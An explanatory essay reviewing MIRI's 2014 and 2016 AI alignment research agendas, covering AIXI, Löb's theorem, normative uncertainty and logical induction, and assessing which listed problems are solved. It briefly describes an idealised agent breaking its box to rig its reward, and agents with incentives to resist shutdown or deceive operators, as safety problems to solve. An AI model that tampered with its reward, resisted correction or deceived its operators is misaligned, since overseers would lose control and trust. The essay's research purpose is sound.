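# MIRI's 2014–2016 research problems: which have been solved, changed, dropped or left open

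## What the two lists asked for

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a nonprofit that became known for mathematical research on making very capable artificial intelligence (AI) safe. Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. In its early years, the staff mostly wrote about the risks of AI and helped run a conference, the Singularity Summit. Open Philanthropy, a large funder of MIRI, dates the shift to technical research to 2013, when the institute took its present name.

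Two MIRI researchers, Nate Soares and Benya Fallenstein, published the institute's first list of open problems on 23 December 2014 as *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*. It has fourteen technical problems and one philosophical problem, and six longer papers give the details. Soares and Fallenstein later revised the text and renamed it *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, and it became a book chapter in 2017. "Agent foundations" here means the study of idealized reasoners and decision-makers to find out what a reliable AI system would have to do. According to MIRI's *Our new technical research agenda overview*, the new title was meant to help readers distinguish the document from a second agenda.

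*Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, the second agenda, was published in July 2016 by Taylor, Yudkowsky, Patrick LaVictoire and Andrew Critch. It named eight research areas. In its announcement, *New paper*, MIRI said it expected the 2016 agenda to help more if advanced AI arrived fairly soon and grew out of the machine learning of the day (programs that learn from data). The 2014 agenda was not based on a strong view of when or how advanced AI would arrive. MIRI planned to split its research time about equally between the two agendas, but later dropped that plan.

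### Why theory came first

Soares and Fallenstein started from the concern that good test results would not be enough for a system smarter than its designers. They cite a 2002 experiment in which Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm (a program that breeds and selects designs) to make an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal. The winning design used the tracks on the circuit board as a radio and amplified a signal from nearby computers. A simulation containing only the parts that seemed to matter would not have revealed this. Soares and Fallenstein argued that designers would also need to know exactly what problem the system has to solve, and why this particular system should solve it. Work on the first question could start in 2014, but the second has to wait until the system exists.

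Their model for such work was chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play it, because each step in a calculating machine follows necessarily from the last, and no chess move does. Shannon's *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (1950) described how a machine could play perfectly. The machine would list every legal move, every reply, and so on until each line ended in a win, a loss or a draw. Every line does end, because a game is drawn after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move. The machine would then work backwards from the endings to find which first moves force a win.

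Nobody can run this recipe. Shannon put the number of lines at about $10^{120}$, and a machine that checked one per microsecond would need over $10^{90}$ years to choose its first move. But he still used it to design a practical program, which searches a few moves deep and then scores the position with a rough formula in which a queen counts 9, a rook 5 and a pawn 1. The formula approximates the exact value (won, drawn or lost) that the full search would give. Without the full search in mind, it would be hard to say what the formula approximates.

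Soares and Fallenstein wanted the same sort of foundation for intelligence in general. In his July 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*, Soares illustrated the argument with someone who owns a computer the size of Jupiter and wants it to fill the universe with as much diamond as possible. Nobody in 2015 could have written a program to do this, even with that much computing power, and Soares took this as a sign that some basic concepts were missing.

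The chess comparison is a little generous to the project. Shannon chose chess partly because its rules and goal are clear, whereas several of the 2014 entries are requests for a clear statement of the problem, with the method to come later. Soares and Fallenstein also admitted that practice has often run ahead of theory. In the first version of their text, they called it crucial, where lives are at risk, "that the theory come first"; in the revised version, they changed this to "certain theoretical insights". They chose problems that looked tractable, neglected, specific to safety and too risky to hand over to AI systems.

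### Ideal learners and ideal agents

For an agent that acts in an unknown world, the nearest thing to Shannon's recipe is AIXI, which the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described in 2000. It builds on older ideas that also appear throughout both agendas.

A **utility function** gives each possible outcome a number, and better outcomes get higher numbers. The **expected utility** of an action is the average of those numbers, weighted by how probable each outcome is if one takes the action. If a dry walk without an umbrella is worth 10, a dry walk with one is worth 8, and a soaking is worth 0, then with a 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it guarantees a dry walk worth 8, so one should take it.

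A **prior** is the set of probabilities that a reasoner assigns before seeing the evidence. Someone who thinks there is a 1% chance that a coin has two heads, and a 99% chance that it is fair, should be about 91% sure of two heads after ten heads in a row. If they had started at exactly zero, they would still be at zero after a million heads, so it matters which hypotheses a prior leaves out.

In **Solomonoff induction**, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, a learner watches a string of 0s and 1s and gives a probability for the next digit. Its hypotheses are all the computable rules for producing such strings, and a rule whose shortest program is *k* bits long starts with a weight of roughly $2^{-k}$. As the digits come in, rules that predict badly lose weight, and the learner's forecast is the weighted average of the rules' forecasts. After 01010101, the program "repeat 01" has far more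 weight than the longer program "print 01 four times, then only 1s", so the learner expects a 0.

*Solomonoff Induction* (Sterkenburg, 2026) reviews what can be proved about mixtures of this kind. If a computable rule generates the string, the learner's forecasts converge to the right probabilities with probability 1. A second guarantee holds for every string, whatever its source. If a forecaster's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened, the learner's total loss exceeds that of any given rule by at most $-\log w$, where *w* is the rule's starting weight. A rule that starts at 1/1024 can therefore beat the learner by at most ten bits, however long the string.

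But no computer can carry this out. Sterkenburg gives a short form of an argument by the philosopher Hilary Putnam. For any predictor that a computer can run, a computer can also produce a string that the predictor never learns, by choosing at each step a digit to which the predictor gave a probability of one half or less. Sterkenburg is also unsure what the preference for short programs contributes, since the guarantees only need every rule to have some weight above zero. Soares and Fallenstein were less worried about this, and wrote that the simplest hypothesis that predicts the data is generally correct.

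**AIXI** adds actions and rewards. On each turn it produces an output and receives an observation and a numerical reward. It considers every program that might be its environment, weighted by simplicity and by fit with what it has seen, and takes the first step of the plan with the highest expected total reward. Soares's example is a box that shows pictures, asks questions about them and scores the answers. Given enough computing power, a bounded version of AIXI would become very good at answering the questions if the box were indestructible. Otherwise, the highest-scoring plan very likely involves breaking the box open and rigging the score.

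Many problems on the 2014 list come from differences between AIXI and a real machine. AIXI is separate from its world and interacts with it only through inputs and outputs. A real machine is an *embedded agent*, meaning it is part of the world it reasons about and its computations run in that world. AIXI also maximizes a signal it receives through its inputs, whereas its designers presumably care about things in the world, such as diamonds or people. Taylor and colleagues reserve the term "utility function" for objectives about things in the agent's model of the world, to distinguish them from such rewards.

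### Proof and its limits

An agent that reasons about other programs, or about its own successors, needs a way to establish facts about computations. Soares and Fallenstein thought formal logic was a good place to start, and the usual system is **Peano Arithmetic** (PA). It has a few axioms about zero, the next number, addition and multiplication, plus the principle of mathematical induction. A sentence is *provable* in PA if a finite chain of logical steps leads to it from the axioms. Numbers can encode programs and proofs, so PA has sentences that amount to "this program eventually prints 1" and "2 + 2 = 4 is provable in PA". Logicians write □φ for "φ is provable".

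**Gödel's second incompleteness theorem** is about one of those sentences, the claim that PA is consistent, meaning that no PA proof ends in a contradiction such as 0 = 1. If PA is consistent, it cannot prove its own consistency. The same is true of any consistent system that includes enough arithmetic and whose axioms a computer could list. A program that accepts only what has a PA proof can check any single proof, but it can never accept the claim that no proof of 0 = 1 exists. Adding that claim as a new axiom doesn't solve the problem, because the stronger system can't prove its own consistency either.

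**Löb's theorem** is more general. It states that if PA proves □φ → φ ("if φ has a proof, then φ is true"), then PA also proves φ. PA therefore cannot prove this implication for every sentence, only for those it can prove anyway. Gödel's result is the case where φ is 0 = 1, since "if 0 = 1 has a proof, then 0 = 1" is another way to state that PA is consistent.

MIRI worried about cases like a robot handing its work to a smarter successor, where both act only when they have a PA proof that the action is safe. The robot would like to reason that the successor will have a proof for whatever it does, so its actions will be safe. But the inference from "has a proof" to "is safe" is □φ → φ, which the robot can prove only for actions that it could have proved safe itself.

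### The twenty-three entries

Soares and Fallenstein sorted their fifteen problems under three challenges. Eight concern agents that reliably pursue whatever goal they have, three concern agents that tolerate their makers' mistakes, and four concern how to specify good goals. Taylor and colleagues wanted objectives that match what people intend, and systems that avoid harmful behavior even when the objective is somewhat wrong. In its announcement, MIRI described the first three of the eight 2016 entries as ways to keep people involved in a system's decisions, and the other five as meant for systems that act on their own.

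| Agenda | Entry | The question in plain words |
|---|---|---|
| 2014, reliable agents | Naturalized induction | What is the learning problem for an agent inside the world it learns about, and how should one score the agent? |
| | Ontology identification | If a goal is about atoms or people, how does one find those things in an agent's model of the world? |
| | Theory of counterfactuals | What procedure always finds the best action open to a given agent in a given world? |
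| | Logical counterfactuals | If a fixed program had made a different choice, what would follow for other programs? |
| | Impossible possibilities | How can a reasoner with limited powers of deduction approximate probabilities over every consistent way to settle all logical sentences? |
| | Logical priors | What starting probabilities for logical sentences are satisfactory and within such a reasoner's reach? |
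| | Vingean reflection | How can an agent reason reliably about a smarter one without working out its every action in advance? |
| | Löbian obstacle | How can an agent become very confident in another that reasons as it does, without paradox? |
| 2014, tolerance of error | Corrigibility | What sort of reasoning reflects the fact that an agent is unfinished and perhaps dangerously flawed? |
| | Utility indifference | Can an agent switch goals on demand and have no incentive to cause or prevent the switch? |
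| | Domesticity | How can one safely give an intelligent agent an incentive to have little impact? |
| 2014, good goals | Multi-level world-models | How can a system build, from sense data, a layered model of the world in which one can locate the things a goal is about? |
| | Ambiguity identification | How can one find the respects in which training data give no guidance? |
| | Operator modeling | How can a system model its operators so that it can extract their preferences, even once the model is very accurate and places them inside the wider world? |
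| | Normative uncertainty (philosophical) | What should one do when unsure what one ought to do? |
| 2016 | Inductive ambiguity identification | How can a system learn to notice, and report, that its training data leave a case undecided? |
| | Robust human imitation | How can a system learn to imitate people at complex and difficult tasks? |
| | Informed oversight | How can a system learn to act in ways that help an intelligent overseer judge its work? |
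| | Generalizable environmental goals | How can a system pursue a goal about the world, as opposed to its own sensor readings? |
| | Conservative concepts | How can a classifier learn a concept that excludes freak examples and edge cases? |
| | Impact measures | What penalty would make a system reach its goal with minimal side effects? |
| | Mild optimization | How can a system stop at "good enough" and not strain for the best possible score? |
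| | Averting instrumental incentives | How can one build systems with no default incentive to deceive their operators or compete for resources? |

The twenty-three questions include two duplicates. MIRI published a chart of correspondences with the 2016 agenda, and two of its pairs are different names for the same question: ambiguity identification with inductive ambiguity identification, and domesticity with impact measures. Of the remaining twenty-one, Taylor and colleagues count corrigibility as a subproblem of averting instrumental incentives. An instrumental incentive is a reason to act that an agent would have under almost any goal, such as a reason to stay switched on. A corrigible agent does not resist or manipulate people who try to correct it or shut it down. Taylor and colleagues also discuss utility indifference under averting instrumental incentives, as one way to let people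 change an agent's objective.

Even the exact matches differ slightly. On ambiguity identification, Soares and Fallenstein asked which dimensions the data neglect, given a data set and a world-model. Taylor and colleagues wanted a way to train a system to notice such gaps and tell its operators. The chart also has some looser matches, such as the one between the 2014 work on world-models and the 2016 entry on environmental goals. The six entries on counterfactuals, logical uncertainty (uncertainty about what follows from facts one already has) and Vingean reflection have no match in the 2016 agenda.

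The standard for a solution also changed between the two lists. A solution that was correct but impossible to run, like Shannon's perfect chess player, would have been real progress on much of the 2014 list. Taylor and colleagues ruled out solutions that are "prohibitively expensive in practice" and solutions that work on current systems but would predictably fail on far more capable ones.

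## How to decide whether a listed problem has been solved

Most entries on the two lists are only a sentence or two long, and a later result can easily look like an answer without being one. It helps to go through the same steps each time:

1. Take the question in its authors' own words.
2. Split it into separate demands.
3. Find the strongest later result that bears on it.
4. Check that result against each demand.
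5. Note what the result assumes.
6. Assign a grade.

The entry on utility indifference shows why the second step matters. There, Soares and Fallenstein required an agent to switch its preferences on demand, to have no incentive to cause the switch, and to have no incentive to prevent it. An agent that shuts down when someone presses a button and never guards the button, but tricks people into pressing it, meets only the first and third requirements.

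Three limitations come up often at the fifth step. Some results assume unlimited computing power. Some assume *realizability*, which means that the true hypothesis is among those the learner considers. The convergence result for Solomonoff induction needs an assumption of this kind. Others only describe what happens in the limit, as the number of steps goes to infinity, so the learner could still be wrong for a very long time.

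How much these assumptions matter depends on the list. An ideal solution that nobody can use, like Shannon's perfect chess player, may solve a 2014 entry but not a 2016 one. For the 2014 list, Soares and Fallenstein gave stating the problems precisely priority over finding practical methods, and wrote that a general theory of reliable decisions would help designers even if it were "too idealized to be directly implemented". Logical induction, a 2016 method for putting probabilities on unproved mathematical statements, is far too slow for practical use, but this doesn't disqualify it as a solution to a 2014 entry. But in the entry on logical priors, Soares and Fallenstein asked for priors that "a bounded reasoner can approximate", so a prior that no computer could approximate would fail.

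| Grade | When it applies |
|---|---|
| Solved | The original question has an answer that meets its authors' demands. |
| Partly solved | An answer meets some of the demands but not others. |
| Reformulated | Work continues, but on a different question. |
| Abandoned | Work has largely stopped without an answer. |
| Open | People still work on the question as first stated, and there is no accepted answer. |

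A problem with any of these grades can also be marked "disputed as ill-posed" if there is a serious argument that the question has no answer as stated.

There are four easy mistakes to make here:

- Crediting a result for a question that nobody listed. In 2016 three researchers solved the grain-of-truth problem, a puzzle about players who learn to predict each other, but it isn't on either list.
- Counting one result twice. An algorithm that finds gaps in training data could answer both ambiguity identification and inductive ambiguity identification, but it would still be one advance.
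- Treating a change of question as an answer. Researchers might stop asking how an agent could be indifferent to a switch of goals, and ask how it could be unsure of its goals. The new question may be better, but the old one still has no answer.
- Treating silence as failure. If papers on a problem stop appearing, perhaps the few people who worked on it changed jobs. This is a reason to grade the problem as abandoned, but it is little evidence that the problem has no solution.

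### A worked case: normative uncertainty

The one philosophical problem on the list is a good test case for deciding what counts as solved, because no proof or experiment could settle it. Soares and Fallenstein asked, "What ought one do when one is uncertain about what one ought to do?" and "What norms govern uncertainty about normative claims?" They raised the problem because an AI system that acts as its operators intend might still face moral questions that the operators cannot answer. For details they cited MacAskill's doctoral thesis in philosophy, *Normative Uncertainty* (2014).

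Answering the first question requires a rule for choosing an act based on someone's *credences* (how likely they think each moral theory is) and each theory's evaluation of the options. The second question is vaguer, but one natural reading also covers how confident people should be in moral claims to begin with.

In *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, Makins (2025) gives the example of a lottery winner who wants to give the money away. The winner has a credence of 0.6 in a view that puts family first and 0.4 in an impartial view that favours whatever does the most good. Under each view, each of the two options has a *choiceworthiness*, which is the strength of the reasons for it.

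| Option | Family-first view (0.6) | Impartial view (0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to relatives | 60 | 10 | 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 10 = 40 |
| Give to a malaria charity | 40 | 1000 | 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 1000 = 424 |

One simple rule, known as **My Favourite Theory**, is to follow the likeliest theory, so the relatives get the money. A second rule is to **maximize expected choiceworthiness**. This treats moral theories as expected utility treats possible states of the world:

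$$EC(A) = \sum_i p_i \, c_i(A)$$

Here $p_i$ is the credence in theory *i*, and $c_i(A)$ is the value of act *A* under that theory. On this rule the charity gets the money, because the choice is very important on the impartial view and minor on the family-first view.

MacAskill defends the second rule and objects to the first. Suppose someone has 60% credence in utilitarianism and 40% in a rival theory, and then learns that utilitarianism comes in two slightly different versions. If they now give 30% to each version, the rival becomes the theory with the most credence, although nothing relevant to the choice has changed. Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied that two theories count as one if they have the same implications in every situation the person will face. But this still divides moral views very finely. MacAskill imagines someone with 2% credence in utilitarianism and 1% in each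 of 98 versions of a view that gives extra weight to the worse off. This person would have to act as a utilitarian, even if the act was wrong according to all 98 versions.

One could also choose the act most likely to be permissible, which fixes the counting problem but still ignores the stakes. In another of MacAskill's cases, a doctor can cure one human, cure two chimpanzees, or split the drug, which almost cures the human and half-cures the chimpanzees. The doctor thinks it equally likely that chimpanzees matter as much as humans and that they don't matter at all. Splitting the drug is slightly wrong on either theory, so it has no chance of being the best act. But it is the only option certain not to be badly wrong, and it has the highest expected choiceworthiness.

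There is also a direct argument for treating moral and factual uncertainty alike, given by MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020). Suppose someone is unsure whether chickens are persons, and can't tell whether the doubt is about what chickens experience or about what makes something a person. It would be strange if they had to find out which it was before deciding whether to eat chicken. The book also argues that we can be uncertain about truths that could not have been otherwise. Someone who hasn't worked out the 1000th digit of π should still pay up to 10 cents for a bet that wins a dollar if it is a 7. This is a reply to the objection that moral truths, unlike the weather, could not have been otherwise. The three admit that standard probability theory doesn't allow for this sort of doubt, which is the same gap that the 2014 entries on logical uncertainty are about.

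### Comparing values across theories

The 424 in the lottery case depends on putting both theories on one scale, and it is unclear what could justify this. Many theories fix, at most, how large one difference in value is compared with another. Their zero point and unit size are arbitrary, as with Celsius and Fahrenheit. Dividing the impartial view's numbers by 100 gives 10 for the charity and 0.1 for the relatives, without changing the theory. But the charity's expected choiceworthiness is then 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 10 = 28, and the relatives' is about 36, so the choice of units has reversed the recommendation.

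Makins distinguishes this from the deeper problem that rival theories may not measure the same kind of thing. Some theories don't provide numbers. The Ten Commandments, for example, forbid theft and murder but don't score either. Tarsney, in *Intertheoretic Value Comparison*, suggests that comparisons are possible within classes of theories that share strong enough principles. This seems right for two versions of utilitarianism that disagree only about, say, how much fish matter, but it is less help to someone unsure whether to accept utilitarianism or Kant's theory.

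MacAskill's thesis has fallback rules for such cases. If theories only rank the options, he recommends the Borda rule, a voting method in which an option earns more points the higher each theory ranks it, weighted by credence in the theory. If their numbers can't be compared across theories, he recommends variance voting, which rescales each theory's values so that all the theories have the same spread. With only the lottery winner's two options, both methods ignore the stakes and favour the relatives, as My Favourite Theory does.

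Ignoring the stakes can also lead to trouble over a series of choices. Suppose someone finds three theories equally likely and faces three yes-or-no decisions. Each "yes" is worth +1 on two of the theories and −10 on the third, and the losing theory is different each time. If the person always chooses the answer that is better on more of the theories, they say "yes" three times, and the total is −8 on every theory. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory*, Gustafsson argues that this kind of problem is general. My Favourite Theory, which he had earlier defended, can prescribe choices that together are worse in expectation according to every theory the person finds at all plausible, and so can the Borda rule and variance normalization.

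Expected choiceworthiness has the opposite weakness, often called *fanaticism*, in which an unlikely theory can determine the decision if the stakes under it are high enough. Suppose the lottery winner also has a credence of 0.001 in a theory on which neglecting one's relatives is a million units worse than anything else. This adds 1000 units to the case for the relatives, far more than the charity's lead of 384, even though the winner is 99.9% sure that the theory is false.

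### Parliaments and bargains

Several philosophers have looked for a compromise between moral theories instead of a weighted average. Bostrom (2009) suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates, and called it "a kind of metaphor". Newberry and Ord (2021) specified some of the rules in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its credence, and the delegates negotiate before they vote. The delegates believe that a lottery will pick the winner, with each option's chance equal to its share of the vote, so even a large majority has a reason to bargain with small groups. In fact, the option with the most votes wins.

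Newberry and Ord give the example of a diner choosing between pork pie, linguine with clams and lentil curry. The diner gives 40% credence to the view that only human welfare counts, 30% to the view that pigs count but clams don't, 10% to the view that all animals count, and 20% to the view that eating pork is forbidden. Under My Favourite Theory, the diner chooses the pie, which they would enjoy most. The linguine is the option most likely to be permissible, at 50%. Newberry and Ord expect the parliament to settle on the curry, since no delegate strongly objects to it.

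We can only say what to expect from the parliament, because its rules are too loose to calculate a result. Newberry and Ord admit this, and also that the parliament's choices can go in a circle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A. Taking decisions one at a time can lead to a result that is worse according to every theory. The parliament could avoid this by settling a whole lifetime of decisions at once, but nobody could work out what it would decide.

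Bargaining theory makes the idea more exact. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019), in *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, start from a "disagreement point", the outcome if the theories fail to agree. They then look for the option that maximizes

$$\prod_i \big(c_i(A) - d_i\big)^{p_i}$$

where $d_i$ is the value of the disagreement point according to theory *i*. Multiplying one theory's values by 100 multiplies this product by the same amount for every option, so the winner doesn't change and nobody has to compare units. But nothing in morality tells us what happens if theories "fail to agree", and the choice of disagreement point affects the result.

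In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025) suggest that, in cases involving money, we treat each theory as if it owned a share equal to its credence and could trade with the others. The lottery winner's two theories have nothing to trade, so 60% of the money goes to the relatives and 40% to the charity. But suppose a donor is split evenly between a theory on which creating happy people is very good and one on which it is very bad. Without a trade, half the money would fund fertility treatment and half contraception, and the two would cancel out. Both theories rank malaria nets above this outcome, so they agree to spend everything on nets.

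This works less well when compromise is impossible. If the question is whether to push someone in front of a trolley, a lottery might give a theory with 10% credence a 10% chance of determining the choice. Kaczmarek and colleagues disagree among themselves about whether this is acceptable, and offer a version without the lottery.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt also object that bargaining over two decisions together can give a different result from bargaining over each separately, and that the choice between these seems arbitrary. Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that the options should be whatever plans a person is able to decide on at the time. This rules out planning a whole life at once, but the details depend on what counts as "able to decide", which they leave open. In 2019, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining was worse than at least one version of expected choiceworthiness.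 In the version published in 2024, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt considered bargaining neither obviously better nor clearly worse.

Makins keeps the averaging but uses numbers that measure how much the person would want each option if a given theory were true. This puts all the numbers on the single scale of that person's desires, so a theory with enormous stakes matters only as much as the person would care about it. The approach seems to partly change the question, from what one ought to do to what it is rational to do given what one wants. It also fits the 2014 agenda poorly, because Soares and Fallenstein were asking what an AI system should be made to want.

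### Is there a question to answer?

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt cite the philosophers Elizabeth Harman, Brian Weatherson and Brian Hedden for the view that moral doubt does not affect what one should do, even if doubt about the facts does. On this view, someone unsure whether eating meat is wrong should do whatever is in fact right, and there is no further rule for what to do when unsure.

MacAskill replies with the case of a diner who would enjoy foie gras and risotto equally, and who is fairly sure that animals don't matter morally. The risotto is better on one theory and worse on none, so there seems to be some sense in which the diner ought to choose it, even if animals don't matter. That sense of "ought" depends on moral doubt. This conclusion is hard to deny, but the case only supports a rule for situations where every theory allows the same option, so it doesn't help the lottery winner.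 MacAskill also thinks that the two sides are partly arguing about different things, since the defenders mostly mean rational norms and the critics moral ones.

Normative uncertainty therefore gets the grade **open, disputed as ill-posed**. Philosophers have produced several fairly precise rules for the first question since 2014, but each has a serious known defect, and Kaczmarek and colleagues still described comparisons between theories as "deeply controversial" in August 2025. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (2023) notes that some researchers have proposed expected choiceworthiness as a rule for AI systems, but being easy to program doesn't make a rule correct. There is less to check on the second question, how confident one should be in each theory, because MacAskill and colleagues mostly set it aside. "Partly solved" would require an answer to at least one of the two questions.

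## Logical uncertainty: putting probabilities on unproved statements

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses a digit of π to show why standard probability theory can't describe someone who knows how to compute π but hasn't done so yet. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Logicians count any true mathematical statement as implied by any other, so "1 + 1 = 2" implies that the digit is a 7. Under the laws of probability, a statement is at least as probable as anything that implies it. An ideal probabilistic reasoner must therefore be as sure of the digit as of 1 + 1 = 2, without calculating anything.

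The 2014 agenda has two entries on this problem. The first, impossible possibilities, is the question of how reasoners with limited powers of deduction can approximate a probability distribution over "complete theories of logic". A complete theory assigns true or false to every sentence without contradiction. Peano Arithmetic (PA) neither proves nor disproves some sentences, so there are many ways to complete it. A *coherent* set of probabilities is a weighted mixture of these completions. If a sentence is true in completions with 30% of the total weight, its probability is 0.3. Every theorem of PA is true in all the completions, so its probability is 1.

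The second entry, logical priors, is to find "a satisfactory set of priors over logical sentences" that a bounded reasoner can approximate. Both entries specify approximation, which matters because, as *Inductive Coherence* (2016) points out, no computable distribution is coherent. At best, a program's estimates can converge to a coherent distribution.

### The position in 2014

In 1964, Haim Gaifman worked out what coherence means, and in 2012 Abram Demski described a computable method that is coherent in the limit. But coherence in the limit barely constrains what a reasoner believes in the meantime. A program could give each sentence probability 0 until it found a proof of it, and still end up certain of every theorem.

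In 2013, Marcus Hutter and three co-authors proposed a prior with another attractive property, now often called the **Gaifman condition**. Under this condition, a reasoner's confidence in a true claim about all numbers approaches certainty as it checks more and more cases. Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes is such a claim, if it is true. Soares and Fallenstein called this prior desirable, but noted that Will Sawin and Demski had proved that no computer can approximate it.

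Sawin and Demski found their result at a MIRI workshop in July 2013, and MIRI's *New report* (2014) announced it. It involves two kinds of sentence:

- A Π₁ sentence says that some finite check succeeds for every number. Goldbach's conjecture is one.
- A Π₂ sentence says that for every number there is another number for which some finite check succeeds. The twin prime conjecture is one, since it says that above every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2.

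The theorem shows that any computable method that converges to certainty about true Π₁ sentences and meets some plausible coherence conditions must give arbitrarily low limiting probabilities to some short, true Π₂ sentences.

A sentence about the method itself shows why. Let S be the sentence "However long this program runs, its estimate for S will later be below one in a thousand." Suppose S is false. Then from some step onwards the estimate never drops below one in a thousand. This is a true Π₁ claim, so the program's estimate for it rises to one. But the claim contradicts S, so the estimate for S must fall to zero, and therefore below one in a thousand, which contradicts the claim. S must therefore be true, so its estimate keeps returning to below one in a thousand and can't converge to anything higher. The same argument works for one in a million.

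In 2014, the known options were a prior with good properties that no computer could approximate, and some computable priors that Soares and Fallenstein did not find fully satisfactory. They also wrote that it wasn't yet clear which properties a prior should have, or which it could have.

### Sentences as shares

Logical induction treats probabilities as prices. Each sentence has a share that is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if it is false, so a price of $0.60 means a probability of 60%. Garrabrant and colleagues then need three more things:

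- A **deductive process** is a growing list of proved sentences. On day *n*, for instance, it might contain every theorem of PA with a proof of at most *n* characters.
- A **trader** is a program that decides each day how many shares of which sentences to buy or sell, given the prices so far. It has to produce its strategy for day *n* in a time that grows only polynomially with *n* (like *n*² or *n*³, and not like 2ⁿ). Its orders must also change continuously with the prices, without sudden jumps.
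- A **plausible world** on day *n* is a way to label every sentence true or false that fits the list so far under the rules for "and", "or" and "not".

Soares and Fallenstein had suggested something very similar to the last item. They wrote that an impossible possibility, for a limited reasoner, could be any assignment of truth values that looks consistent so far. The reasoner discards the assignment once it finds a contradiction.

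Let $T_i$ be the trader's purchases and sales on day *i*, including the cash paid or received, and let $\mathbb{W}(\cdot)$ be the value of a set of holdings in world $\mathbb{W}$. The trader **exploits** the market if the set

$$\Big\{\, \mathbb{W}\big(T_1 + T_2 + \dots + T_n\big) \;:\; n \geq 1,\ \mathbb{W} \text{ plausible on day } n \,\Big\}$$

has a lower limit but no upper limit. In other words, the trader risks a fixed amount and can make any amount. A **logical inductor** is a computable series of daily prices that no polynomial-time trader exploits.

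For example, suppose a simple program lists one true sentence a day, and a proof of each sentence appears a week after its listing. The market prices every new sentence at $0.60. A trader who buys one share a day makes $0.40 on each. At most seven shares are unsettled at any time, so the trader can never be down more than 7 × $0.60 = $4.20. By day 100, 93 shares have paid out, for a profit of $37.20. Even if the last seven shares were worthless, the trader would be $33 ahead. This profit grows without limit, so a market with these prices is not a logical inductor. A price stuck at $0.99 would also fail, though the profit would grow more slowly. The prices of new sentences must therefore rise towards $1.

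The proofs could also take longer and longer to arrive, perhaps a week for the first, a year for the second and a million years for the third. The trader can then wait for each share to pay out before buying another. Its profits grow extremely slowly, but still without limit. So a logical inductor eventually gives each new sentence a price near $1 on the day it is listed, however long the proof takes to arrive.

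A trader can also profit without knowing which of the statements it bets on are true. Suppose PA proves "A or B" but neither A nor B. If A costs $0.20 and B costs $0.30, ten shares of each cost $5 in total. Once "A or B" is on the list, those shares are worth at least $10 in every plausible world.

### How the algorithm finds its prices

To meet this standard, the prices must account for how the traders will react to them, so it isn't obvious that such prices exist. Garrabrant and colleagues proved that a computable logical inductor exists for every deductive process, and gave a three-step algorithm for one.

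**1. Find prices at which one trader can't profit.** If the price of a sentence is *p* and the trader would buy *t*(*p*) shares at that price (a negative number means selling), adjust the price to

$$p' = \max\big(0, \min(1,\ p + t(p))\big)$$

By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, a continuous adjustment of this kind leaves at least one price unchanged, or at least one set of prices when there are many sentences. If the trader buys 0.8 − *p* shares at price *p*, the fixed point is 0.8, where it doesn't trade. If it buys one share at any price, the fixed point is 1, and it pays $1 for a share that can't be worth more. A computer can search for fractions close enough to the fixed point that the trader makes at most $2^{-n}$ dollars on day *n* in any world, so its total profit is always less than $1.

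**2. The algorithm combines all the traders into one.** A program can list every polynomial-time trader. The algorithm makes copies of each with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, and scales back any trade that could lose more than the copy's budget. The copy of trader number *k* with budget *b* gets weight $2^{-k-b}$. With these weights, the combined "trading firm" can never lose more than $2. Only the first *n* traders take part on day *n*, which keeps the calculation finite.

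**3. Each day, set prices against the trading firm.** If a trader could exploit the market, its share of the firm would give the firm unlimited profits too. But step 1 keeps the firm's profits below $1, so no trader can exploit the market.

The continuity rule deals with sentences that refer to their own price, such as "The price of this sentence today is below $0.50." A trader that bought at any price below $0.50 and sold at any other price would trade at every price. If its orders instead vary continuously with the price, they must pass through zero between buying and selling, so at some price it does neither.

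### What a logical inductor learns

Many other properties follow from the same criterion. The usual proof is to describe a trader who would get rich if the property failed.

| Property | What Garrabrant and colleagues proved |
|---|---|
| Convergence | The price of each sentence settles down. If it swung between $0.40 and $0.60 forever, a trader could keep buying low and selling high. |
| Coherence in the limit | The final prices form a probability distribution over the complete theories that fit the axioms. |
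| Logical relationships | If a program provably outputs 0, 1 or 2 on each input, the prices of the three outputs come to add up to about $1, even for inputs on which nobody has had time to run it. |
| Statistical patterns | If no efficient method can predict very late digits of π, the price of "this digit is a 7" approaches $0.10 while the digit is unknown. |
| Calibration | Among sentences priced near $0.80, the share that are true tends to about 80%, provided it settles down at all. |
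| Non-dogmatism | If the axioms neither prove nor refute a sentence, its final price is strictly between $0 and $1. |
| Beliefs about its own beliefs | Prices for statements about the inductor's current prices become accurate. For a series of sentences that each say "My price today is below $0.80", the prices approach $0.80. |

A logical inductor also comes to trust its own later prices, which matters for Vingean reflection.

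The condition on calibration matters when the frequency of true sentences never settles. Garrabrant and colleagues describe a series of sentences in groups of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, where a single unpredictable digit of π makes a whole group true or false. A good reasoner should give each sentence a probability of 50%, but it will look badly wrong after a billion true sentences in a row, and wrong in the other direction after the next false group. In such cases, the theorem guarantees only that the inductor will look well calibrated from time to time.

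### What is missing

The algorithm is so slow partly because it searches through possible prices by brute force. Users also can't direct it to focus its computation on a particular question, such as Goldbach's conjecture.

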